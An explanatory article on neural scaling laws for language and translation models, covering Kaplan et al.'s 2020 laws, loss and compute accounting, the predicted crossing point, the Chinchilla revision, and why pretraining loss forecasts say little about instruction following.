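# Neural scaling laws from Kaplan et al. to machine translation, and their limits for predicting instruction following

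## What a scaling law measures

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of past training runs, that predicts how a neural network's error falls as the network, its training data or the computing power used to train it grows. A language model produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time, and its error is usually measured as the average error of those predictions. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found the same kind of curve in four fields, including translation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) then set out the laws for language models in a form that later researchers have either used or disputed.

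Scaling laws are of practical interest because a large training run is expensive, and whoever pays for it would like to know beforehand what it will produce. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a researcher trains many small, cheap models, fits a formula to their results, and uses it to forecast the error of a much larger run before committing the computing power. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the computing power to predict GPT-4's final error on a body of internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and the forecast was highly accurate.

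### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their training collection of web pages held 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The network uses them to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next in a given text. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

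Researchers score the trained model on held-out text, which they kept out of training, because a model can do well on its training text by memorising it. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this. At each position, the researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss, or loss for short, measured in nats.

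Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25 after "I really like", the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats. If it gave "really" a probability of 0.5 and "like" a probability of 0.125, the losses on those tokens are 0.69 and 2.08, and the average over the three is again 1.39. A probability of 1 for the right token would give a loss of zero, and a probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.61. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.82.

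Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 nats is a perplexity of 4, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two measures as equivalent, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. The logarithm makes improvements look smaller than they are. When the loss falls by 0.1 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens rises by about 10%.

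A loss figure means little unless we know which text it was measured on and which tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) was used. Longer tokens are harder to predict, and some texts are more predictable than others. These differences can complicate comparisons even between one company's models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a chart of the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

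### The power law and its floor

Most scaling laws are power laws. In the simplest version,

L = A · X^(−α)

where L is the loss, X is the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the computing power, and A and α are constants that the researcher fits to the data. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. With an exponent of 0.1, every tenfold increase in X multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, and it makes no difference whether the increase is from one million to ten million or from one billion to ten billion. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − α log X. That is the equation of a straight line with slope −α, so on a chart with logarithmic axes a forecaster can extend the line through the small runs to the size of the large one.

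The line cannot stay straight for ever. Many different words could properly follow "My sister's name is", and no amount of training will tell a model which of them a stranger wrote. The part of the loss that comes from this is the irreducible loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, writes the law with this floor as

L = L∞ + A · X^(−α)

When the loss has a floor, L∞, only the reducible loss, L − L∞, follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. The total loss levels off. The table below shows how much this can matter, using invented values for the floor (1.5 nats), A (2) and the exponent (0.1).

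| Computing power (smallest run = 1) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Forecast from a straight line through the first two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 2.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.32 | 1.82 | 1.29 |

A forecaster who left out the floor would predict a loss 0.18 nats too low at ten thousand times the smallest run, and would eventually predict a loss below what is possible. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 included a floor. Researchers cannot observe the floor directly, so they have to infer it from the slight bend in the curve, and small runs show little of that bend. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises about using loss as a yardstick.

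Small runs can also mislead if researchers choose poor values for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on a model of 268 million. They found no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. The smallest models were the hardest to tune. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A scaling law therefore describes the best run at each size, and a forecaster who tunes small runs carelessly may find no law to extrapolate.

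*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus on how far, in orders of magnitude, a scaling law stays accurate beyond the training runs used to fit it. Most of the papers trained only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### Counting compute

Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The standard approximation is

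C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 as follows. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many, so four more.

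Training takes so many operations that Kaplan and colleagues state the total in petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 10^15 operations per second for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens in a single pass takes about 2.1 × 10^20 operations, or 2.4 PF-days.

Scaling laws can be hard to compare because researchers count parameters, compute and data differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and back, because the curves came out cleaner without them. Li and colleagues point out that the factor of 6 in the formula for compute can fail for models with very long inputs, where relating distant tokens to each other takes additional compute. In the same formula, D includes every repetition of the data, while a law for the effect of data often assumes that each token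 appears only once.

### Decoder-only and encoder-decoder models

Most models in the scaling literature are Transformers, networks in which the computation at each token can draw directly on other tokens in the text. A decoder-only Transformer treats everything as one running text and predicts each token from those before it. Kaplan and colleagues mainly studied decoder-only models.

In an encoder-decoder Transformer that translates German into English, the encoder processes the whole German sentence, and the decoder then writes the English sentence token by token, using both the encoder's output and the English already written. Researchers first fitted scaling laws to Transformer translation models in 2021, using this design. In a scaling law for such a model, the loss is an average over the tokens of the translation only, given the source sentence, and "model size" becomes two numbers,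 since a developer can enlarge the encoder or the decoder alone.

### The first curves, in translation and elsewhere

Translation was the first case in the 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Their method was simple, though it used about 50 years of processor time. They shuffled a large training set and cut it into portions, starting at around a thousandth of the whole and roughly doubling in size each time. For each portion, they searched for the model that did best on a fixed held-out set and plotted its error against the amount of data.

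For translation, they used 4.5 million German–English sentence pairs and an encoder-decoder model built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text in sequence. They also tested language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found power laws in all four areas. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents, assuming that the curve stays far above its floor.

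| Field | Score on held-out data | Exponent | Growth in data needed to halve the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Language modelling, by word | loss | 0.0656 | about 39,000 times |
| Image classification | share of images wrong | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition | share of characters wrong | 0.299 | about 10 times |

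Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the exponents they measured were so much smaller. They also found that a better architecture lowered the whole curve without changing its slope. If that holds in general, a forecaster can tell from a small experiment which of two designs will perform better at a larger scale.

When Hestness and colleagues kept a translation model at a fixed size of 17 million or 48 million parameters and added data, its error levelled off because the model had run out of capacity. A larger model would have reached a lower error. A constant in a fitted formula is therefore not always the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of language. The exponent also depended on the choice of score. The same image models had an exponent of 0.309 when only the model's first guess counted and 0.488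 when any of its top five guesses could be right. The translation result measures the share of wrong tokens, which is neither the loss nor a judgement of translation quality.

### From base model to assistant

The language models that people use are trained in several stages, and the loss in a scaling law usually comes from the first. In this stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, whose loss on held-out text is the pretraining loss. All later training is called post-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

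In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, and notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

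OpenAI's loss history shows the gap over a longer period. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz thinks that during the slower period, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training. Their chart plots loss against dates, so it is not a scaling law. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against compute.

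Instruction following means doing what the prompt asks, including its constraints, even when some other continuation would be more likely. For example, a model given the prompt "Complete the sentence with any colour except blue: On a clear day the sky is" should answer "grey", "pink" or any other colour except blue, although "blue" is the most likely next word in ordinary text. Training rewards a base model for predicting the word that would tend to come next in text like its training data. That word may follow the instruction, if the data contain many instructions that people then carried out, or it may be "blue". The difference barely affects the average loss over billions of tokens, because prompts of this kind make up a tiny part of the held-out text.

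Forecasting instruction following from a training budget takes three predictions. The first predicts the loss from parameters, data and compute. The second predicts a task score from that loss, such as BLEU, which rates a machine translation by its overlap with a human one. The third predicts from that score whether the model will follow instructions. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered only the first step, from compute to loss.

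## Predicting loss from model size, data and compute

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published their scaling laws on 23 January 2020. The paper gives one law each for language models limited by their number of parameters, their training data or their compute, and further laws for cases where two of these limits apply at once. The researchers also worked out that their laws contradict each other at very large scale.

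### The experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages linked from Reddit. They kept only links with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval, as a rough sign that people had found the page interesting or useful. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps. In each step, the model processed a batch of 524,288 tokens and its parameters were then adjusted once. A run of this length processed 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the whole collection.

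These parameter counts leave out the embeddings, which make up most of a small model but very little of a large one. The rest of a Transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, where the width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. A network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 393,000 of these parameters, plus 6.4 million in its token embeddings. A network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has 1.47 billion, plus 80 million in its token embeddings. When Kaplan and colleagues included the embeddings, the loss seemed to depend on both the number of layers and total size. When they excluded the embeddings, models of different depths fell on a single line, apart from those with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions.

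### One limit at a time

The three basic laws are

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076, with Nc = 8.8 × 10^13 parameters

L(D) = (Dc / D)^0.095, with Dc = 5.4 × 10^13 tokens

L(Cmin) = (Cc / Cmin)^0.050, with Cc = 3.1 × 10^8 PF-days

L(N) is the loss of a model with N parameters trained nearly to convergence on ample data. L(D) is the loss of a large model trained on only D tokens until the held-out loss stops falling. L(Cmin) is the loss when compute is the only limit and the model is the best size for that compute. Cmin is the least compute that could reach a given loss, and calculating it requires a correction for batch size, explained below.

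For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Nc/N is about 58,700, which raised to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30 nats. For 175 billion parameters, the same formula gives 1.60 nats. Making the model 117 times as large therefore lowers the predicted perplexity from about ten to about five, where a perplexity of ten is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The predictions for 175 billion parameters are extrapolations, since the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion.

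| Quantity | Loss after doubling it | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.95 times as high | about 9,100 times |
| Training tokens | 0.94 times as high | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, best use | 0.97 times as high | about 1 million times |

Each constant is the model size, amount of data or amount of compute at which its formula gives a loss of 1 nat. Kaplan and colleagues say the constants have no fundamental meaning, because they change with the vocabulary and the tokenizer. A forecaster who uses another tokenizer therefore has to fit new constants.

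The evidence is much more limited for data than for model size or compute. The fits covered about eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in parameters, but only a little over two in data. The data law also came from a single model shape, with 36 layers and about 700 million parameters, trained on subsets of WebText2 of different sizes.

None of the three formulas sets a lower limit above zero on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to level off before reaching zero, but they saw no flattening in their data that they could use to estimate where. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), later researchers mostly added a constant to the power law because it fitted better.

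More recent small models improve with compute at a similar rate. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists the best runs of a model series based on the Qwen3.5 design, with losses of 3.47 nats at 10^18 operations, 3.03 at 10^19 and 2.71 at 10^20. These losses give an exponent of about 0.054 over the whole range, with 0.059 over the first tenfold increase in compute and 0.049 over the second. A loss floor would make the exponent fall like this, but two intervals are too few to show that a floor is the cause.

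### Model shape and other kinds of text

Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a Transformer mattered little when its total size stayed the same. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Even a difference of a few percent matters, though, because loss falls slowly as models grow. By the scaling law for model size, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 50% more parameters.

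Changing the type of network had a clearer effect. LSTMs, the older networks that Hestness and colleagues used for translation, matched Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where Transformers made better use of the preceding text. Kaplan et al. also tested Transformers that reuse the same parameters, which did slightly better than standard ones with the same number of parameters but slightly worse with the same compute.

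The researchers trained the models only on WebText2 but also measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a broad collection of web pages. On all of these, loss fell with model size at nearly the same rate as on WebText2, with a roughly constant offset. A model's loss on WebText2 was enough to predict its loss on the other texts, whether it was a small model at the end of training or a large one partway through. A forecaster could therefore measure the offset once and use it to predict loss on another kind of text, though translation researchers later found that the exponent differed between some test sets.

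### Model size and data together

A large model with too little data overfits, which means that it learns details of its training text that do not carry over to new text. To predict the loss when both size and data are limited, Kaplan and colleagues combined two of the laws:

L(N, D) = [ (Nc / N)^(αN/αD) + Dc / D ]^αD

Fitting all four constants together gave αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10^13 and Dc = 1.8 × 10^13, slightly different from the separate fits. The researchers chose the form of the equation on three principles:

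1. A change of tokenizer should multiply every loss by roughly the same factor. The equation allows for this because Nc and Dc can absorb the factor.
2. With unlimited data, the equation should reduce to the law for model size alone. With an unlimited model, it should reduce to the law for data alone.
3. When data are plentiful, the remaining penalty for overfitting should shrink in proportion to 1/D. Overfitting comes from random variation in the training sample, and the variance of a sample shrinks at that rate.

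Kaplan and colleagues call the third principle more speculative than the others. It is the reason the equation is asymmetric, with only Nc/N having its own exponent inside the brackets. They considered the good fit a better argument for the equation than any of the principles. The fit failed only for the smallest training set, about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data took 40 steps.

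The equation gives these losses, in nats, for two model sizes:

| Parameters | 1 billion tokens | 22.9 billion tokens (WebText2) | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.78 | 2.31 | 2.25 |
| 15 billion | 2.75 | 2.09 | 1.89 |

Making the model ten times larger lowers the loss by 0.36 nats with unlimited data, but by only 0.03 nats with a billion tokens. With that little data, the money would be better spent on more of it.

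The researchers also worked out how much data a model needs to avoid a noticeable penalty. Identical runs with different random starting values varied by about 0.02 in their loss, so they treated a smaller penalty as negligible. This gives

D ≥ 5,000 · N^0.74

A model of one billion parameters needs about 23 billion training tokens to avoid overfitting, which is almost exactly the size of WebText2. A model 8 times larger needs 8^0.74, or about 5, times as much data. Following this rule does not give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

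### Training time and batch size

The loss also depends on how long training lasts. For a model with ample data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(N, S) = (Nc / N)^0.077 + (Sc / Smin)^0.76

with Nc = 6.5 × 10^13 and Sc = 2,100. Smin is the number of steps that the run would have needed with a very large batch. The first term is the loss that the model would eventually reach, and the second is how far it still has to go. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the first term is 2.28 nats. The second is 0.31 after 10,000 such steps and 0.05 after 100,000. Because Sc and the exponent 0.76 are about the same for models of all sizes, a researcher can use the early part of a run to estimate roughly where a longer run would end. The very earliest part is no use for this, since the equation fits poorly there.

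Combining this law with the one for limited data gives an estimate of when to stop a run that is going to overfit:

Sstop ≥ Sc / [L(N, D) − L(N, ∞)]^(1/0.76)

The difference in the brackets is the overfitting penalty. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on a billion tokens, it is 0.53 nats, so training should last at least 4,800 steps. It may need to last longer because the loss falls more slowly when data are limited.

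The batch size affects both the number of steps and the total compute. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how to adjust the parameters, so training takes fewer steps. Beyond a certain size, the additional text adds little and the compute spent on it is mostly wasted. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that

(S / Smin − 1) · (E / Emin − 1) = 1

where S is the number of steps to reach a given loss and E is the number of tokens processed on the way. Smin and Emin are the lowest possible values of each, and no run can achieve both at once. The critical batch size, Emin/Smin, is a compromise that takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found that it depends on the loss and not directly on the size of the model:

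Bcrit = B* / L^(1/0.21), with B* = 2 × 10^8 tokens

By this formula, the critical batch size is about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 nats and 1.1 million at 3 nats. The best batch size therefore keeps changing during training, and it also depends on the loss that the researcher is aiming for. Kaplan and colleagues kept a fixed batch in most runs and corrected the results afterwards:

Smin = S / (1 + Bcrit / B)

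Cmin = C / (1 + B / Bcrit)

Kaplan and colleagues trained with batches of 524,288 tokens, almost twice the critical size at a loss of 4 nats. A run with very small batches could have reached that loss with about a third of the compute. Without a correction for batch size, the compute law has an exponent of 0.057 and a constant of 1.6 × 10^7 PF-days. The forecasts differ at large scale, where the uncorrected law predicts 1.52 nats at 10,000 PF-days and the corrected one predicts 1.68. Kaplan and colleagues recommend the corrected version for predictions.

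### Where the compute exponent comes from

Kaplan and colleagues measured the compute exponent directly, but they could also derive it from the other laws. Compute is 6 · N · B · S, where N is model size, B is batch size and S is the number of steps, so the derivation depends on how each of these has to grow as the target loss falls.

Suppose that compute and batch size are fixed. A model with 1% more parameters then has to train for 1% fewer steps. The first term of L(N, S) falls by about 0.076% of its value, and the second rises by about 0.76% of its value. The best model size is the one at which these two changes cancel out, which happens when the second term is a tenth of the first. Since the two terms keep this ratio at every scale, both are proportional to the total loss L. It follows that

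- N grows in proportion to L^(−1/0.076),
- S grows in proportion to L^(−1/0.76),
- B grows in proportion to L^(−1/0.21), from the formula for the critical batch size.

Multiplying the three gives compute in terms of loss, and turning that around gives an exponent of

1 / (1/0.76 + 1/0.21 + 1/0.076) = 1 / (1.32 + 4.76 + 13.16) ≈ 0.052

The measured exponent for compute was 0.050, close to the value derived from the laws for training time, batch size and model size. All of these laws were fitted to the same set of models, so their agreement shows that the fits are consistent but does not test them at a larger scale.

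The derivation also says how to spend a given amount of compute, which Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, considers the core of the subject. Training should stop when the loss is still about 10% above what the model could eventually reach. Compared with training to within 2% of that level, this takes 65% less compute for the same loss, using a model 2.7 times as large and about an eighth as many steps. The best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute and the data as the 0.27 power:

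N = 1.3 × 10^9 · Cmin^0.73

D = 2 × 10^10 · Cmin^0.27

With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about 5 times as large on about twice as much text. The size does not have to be exact, since models from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size need at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) later found that model size and data should grow in almost equal proportion.

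### The contradiction

Kaplan and colleagues noticed a problem with their advice to add data slowly. The data law gives a lower limit on the loss that any model can reach with a given number of tokens. The loss predicted by the compute law falls faster than this limit, so it must eventually drop below it. The table shows the limit and the predicted loss, calculated with the constants above.

| Compute (PF-days) | Loss predicted from compute | Lowest loss possible with the recommended data |
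|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters and 1.7 nats per token. At least one of the laws must fail there or earlier. They warn that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because the two curves meet at a shallow angle, so a small change in an exponent moves the crossing a long way. Even that range may be too narrow, since using the data constants from the joint fit (0.103 and 1.8 × 10^13) moves the crossing to about 260,000 PF-days and 1.42 nats per token.

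The simplest reading is that the formulas stop working somewhere before this point. Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured, more boldly, that the crossing marks the stage at which a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language per token, its irreducible loss, and the curves would have to level off at or before that value. Their law for model size does not level off. It predicts a loss of 1.7 nats at only about 80 billion parameters and lower losses for larger models.

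If there is such a floor, small improvements close to it may matter more than they appear to. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with an imaginary dataset with random tokens added to every passage. No model could predict those tokens, so they would raise every model's loss by the same amount. The distance from this noise level would then be a better measure of a model, and even a small reduction in that distance could mean a large improvement in the model.

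*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020), a follow-up to Kaplan et al., based its laws for images, video and other data on how far the loss is above a floor, which it fitted separately for each kind of data. Under plausible assumptions, the floor estimates the entropy of the data, and the rest of the loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For language, the paper plotted only the total loss.

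### Training runs beyond the crossing

The crossing point, where the scaling laws were predicted to break down, was several orders of magnitude beyond any run in the 2020 study. Developers have since passed it in compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or about 440,000 PF-days, which is 44 times the compute at the crossing point.

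This does not settle whether the laws broke down, because Meta did not follow the 2020 advice. For that much compute, the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues give an optimum of more than 10 trillion parameters and less than 1 trillion tokens. Meta trained a far smaller model on far more data, which avoided the data shortage that causes the contradiction. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta also fitted its own scaling laws, using runs of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations.

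For a model of this size trained on this much text, the 2020 joint law for model size and data predicts a loss of 1.47 nats per token. The 2020 compute law, which assumes the much larger model, predicts 1.39. Llama's loss per token cannot be compared directly with either prediction, because Llama uses a different tokenizer.

Dividing the loss by the length of the text removes the effect of the tokenizer. WebText2 has 4.3 characters per token, so the conjectured 1.7 nats per token is about 0.57 bits per character (one bit is 0.693 nats). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists a loss of 0.542 bits per byte for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.548 for DeepSeek's own model. A byte of English text is nearly always one character, so both losses are slightly below the conjectured floor. But DeepSeek measured them on the Pile, which includes computer code as well as prose, and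 some of that text may be easier to predict than web pages. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence against 1.7 nats per token as the entropy of language, and a firmer conclusion would require measuring the loss on WebText2 itself.

A newer estimate of the floor is close to the old one of 1.7 nats per token. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, or about 1.77 nats per token at 4.3 characters per token. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte, about 7% above that floor. These models saw at most 512 bytes of text, roughly 120 of WebText2's tokens, whereas Kaplan and colleagues gave theirs up to 1,024 tokens. Text is harder to predict with less context, so the floor should be lower for longer passages, and the match between the two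 estimates may be a coincidence.

The largest developers' own records show no visible levelling off in loss either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham showed that OpenAI's loss on its internal code fell faster in 2026 than before. In December 2026, Kaplan, who led the 2020 study with Sam McCandlish, published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two curves differ in their data and units, so only their shapes are comparable. Neither curve plots loss against compute. They show that developers are still finding ways to lower the loss, but not whether the 2020 formulas would have predicted the size of the decrease.

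### The paper's own caveats

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for any of their laws. They found the dependence on model size and compute especially mysterious, and noted that without a theory it is hard to know when to trust the formulas. They hoped someone would find a theory that explains the laws, much as statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules.

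*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) tries to explain scaling laws theoretically. It starts from the loss of a model that sees no context and subtracts the improvement from each additional token of context. For every context length, the text itself limits how well any model can predict the next token, and a model's loss approaches that limit from above. Even so, *From Approximation to Emergence* advises treating a scaling law as a local description of the data, because different experimental conditions can give different slopes.

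The paper also lists practical gaps. The researchers did not test whether better methods of preventing overfitting would change the data law, and they had little confidence in the formula for the critical batch size far outside the range of losses they had measured. They tuned the learning rate but may have missed other settings that affect how the loss scales. They also did not try higher learning rates in runs that ended early, although higher rates sometimes work in short runs. This could affect the compute law in particular, because the most compute-efficient runs end early.

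Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss makes a model better at useful language tasks. They suspected that a smooth decline in loss could hide abrupt changes in what models can do, just as steady economic growth can hide which technologies are behind it. In 2026, Raschka found it fascinating how well loss still correlates with perceived real-world performance, and Lorica noted that lower losses had come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Those observations compare successive models whose later stages of training also changed, so a forecaster cannot use them to determine how much of the progress came from the lower loss.

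## Dividing a compute budget, and what shifts the curve

A developer with a fixed compute budget for a training run must divide it between a larger model and more text. Compute is roughly 6 · N · D, so doubling the parameters (N) means halving the tokens (D). The rule that Kaplan and colleagues derived in 2020 calls for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data when compute increases tenfold. In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that both should grow about 3.2 times. The gap widens with scale. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the 2020 rule calls for a model 155 times as large and 6.5 times as much text, while the 2022 rule calls for about 32 times as much of both.

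By then, developers had built several very large models in line with the older advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Jurassic-1 had 178 billion and DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

### Three estimates of the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best division of compute.

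The first method used whole training curves. The researchers trained each size of model for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they found the run with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the model sizes of those runs.

For the second, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so at each budget the loss falls and then rises as model size increases. They fitted a parabola to each budget's losses and took its lowest point as the best size.

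The third way was to fit a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the fitted values as E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. For a model of Gopher's size and training data, the formula gives a loss of 1.693 + 0.053 + 0.221, or 1.967 nats. The penalty for limited data is about four times the penalty for limited size, which suggests that Gopher was too large for its compute budget.

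The best split of compute comes from balancing penalties as Kaplan and colleagues did, but with the data penalty replacing the penalty for short training. Model size N should grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and data D as C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are close, both powers are close to one half. In the 2020 laws, the penalty for short training had a much larger exponent than the penalty for small models, so most of any new compute went into model size.

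| Estimate | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Growth in size and data with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 laws | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 and 1.9 times |
| 2022, training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 and 3.2 times |
| 2022, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 and 3.2 times |
| 2022, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 and 3.5 times |

### Chinchilla against Gopher

All three methods implied that Gopher's compute, 5.76 × 10^23 operations, would have been better used to train a much smaller model. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by using the same budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, it answered 67.5% of questions correctly, more than 7 percentage points above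 Gopher. Because it has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it also needs only about a quarter of the operations to process each token.

This was a forecast, made from runs with less than a hundredth of the compute. But comparing one pair of models can only show that Gopher had too little data for its size, not whether the exponent is 0.50 or 0.46. According to the fitted formula, a run that balanced model size and data well could have matched Gopher's loss with about a third of the compute.

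Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though many developers now depart from it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimises loss for a given amount of training compute. A company that expects heavy use of a model may prefer to train a smaller one for longer, because a smaller model uses less compute per answer. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama on about 143 tokens per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 286, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,875. The 2022 Chinchilla formula predicts that a model with Llama 3's size and data would have a loss only about 0.03 nats above the lowest possible for the same training compute. This estimate is rough because Meta used different text and a different tokenizer.

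### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that Kaplan and colleagues had undervalued short runs because of how they set the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, which reduces the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, set for a run of about 130 billion tokens. When they used the loss partway through to estimate what a shorter run would achieve, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a short run with its own schedule.

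That matters for the exponent because training runs are short at small budgets, so a large model can train on very few tokens. If the experiment exaggerates how much this hurts performance, smaller models look best at small budgets, and the best model size then appears to grow faster with compute than it really does.
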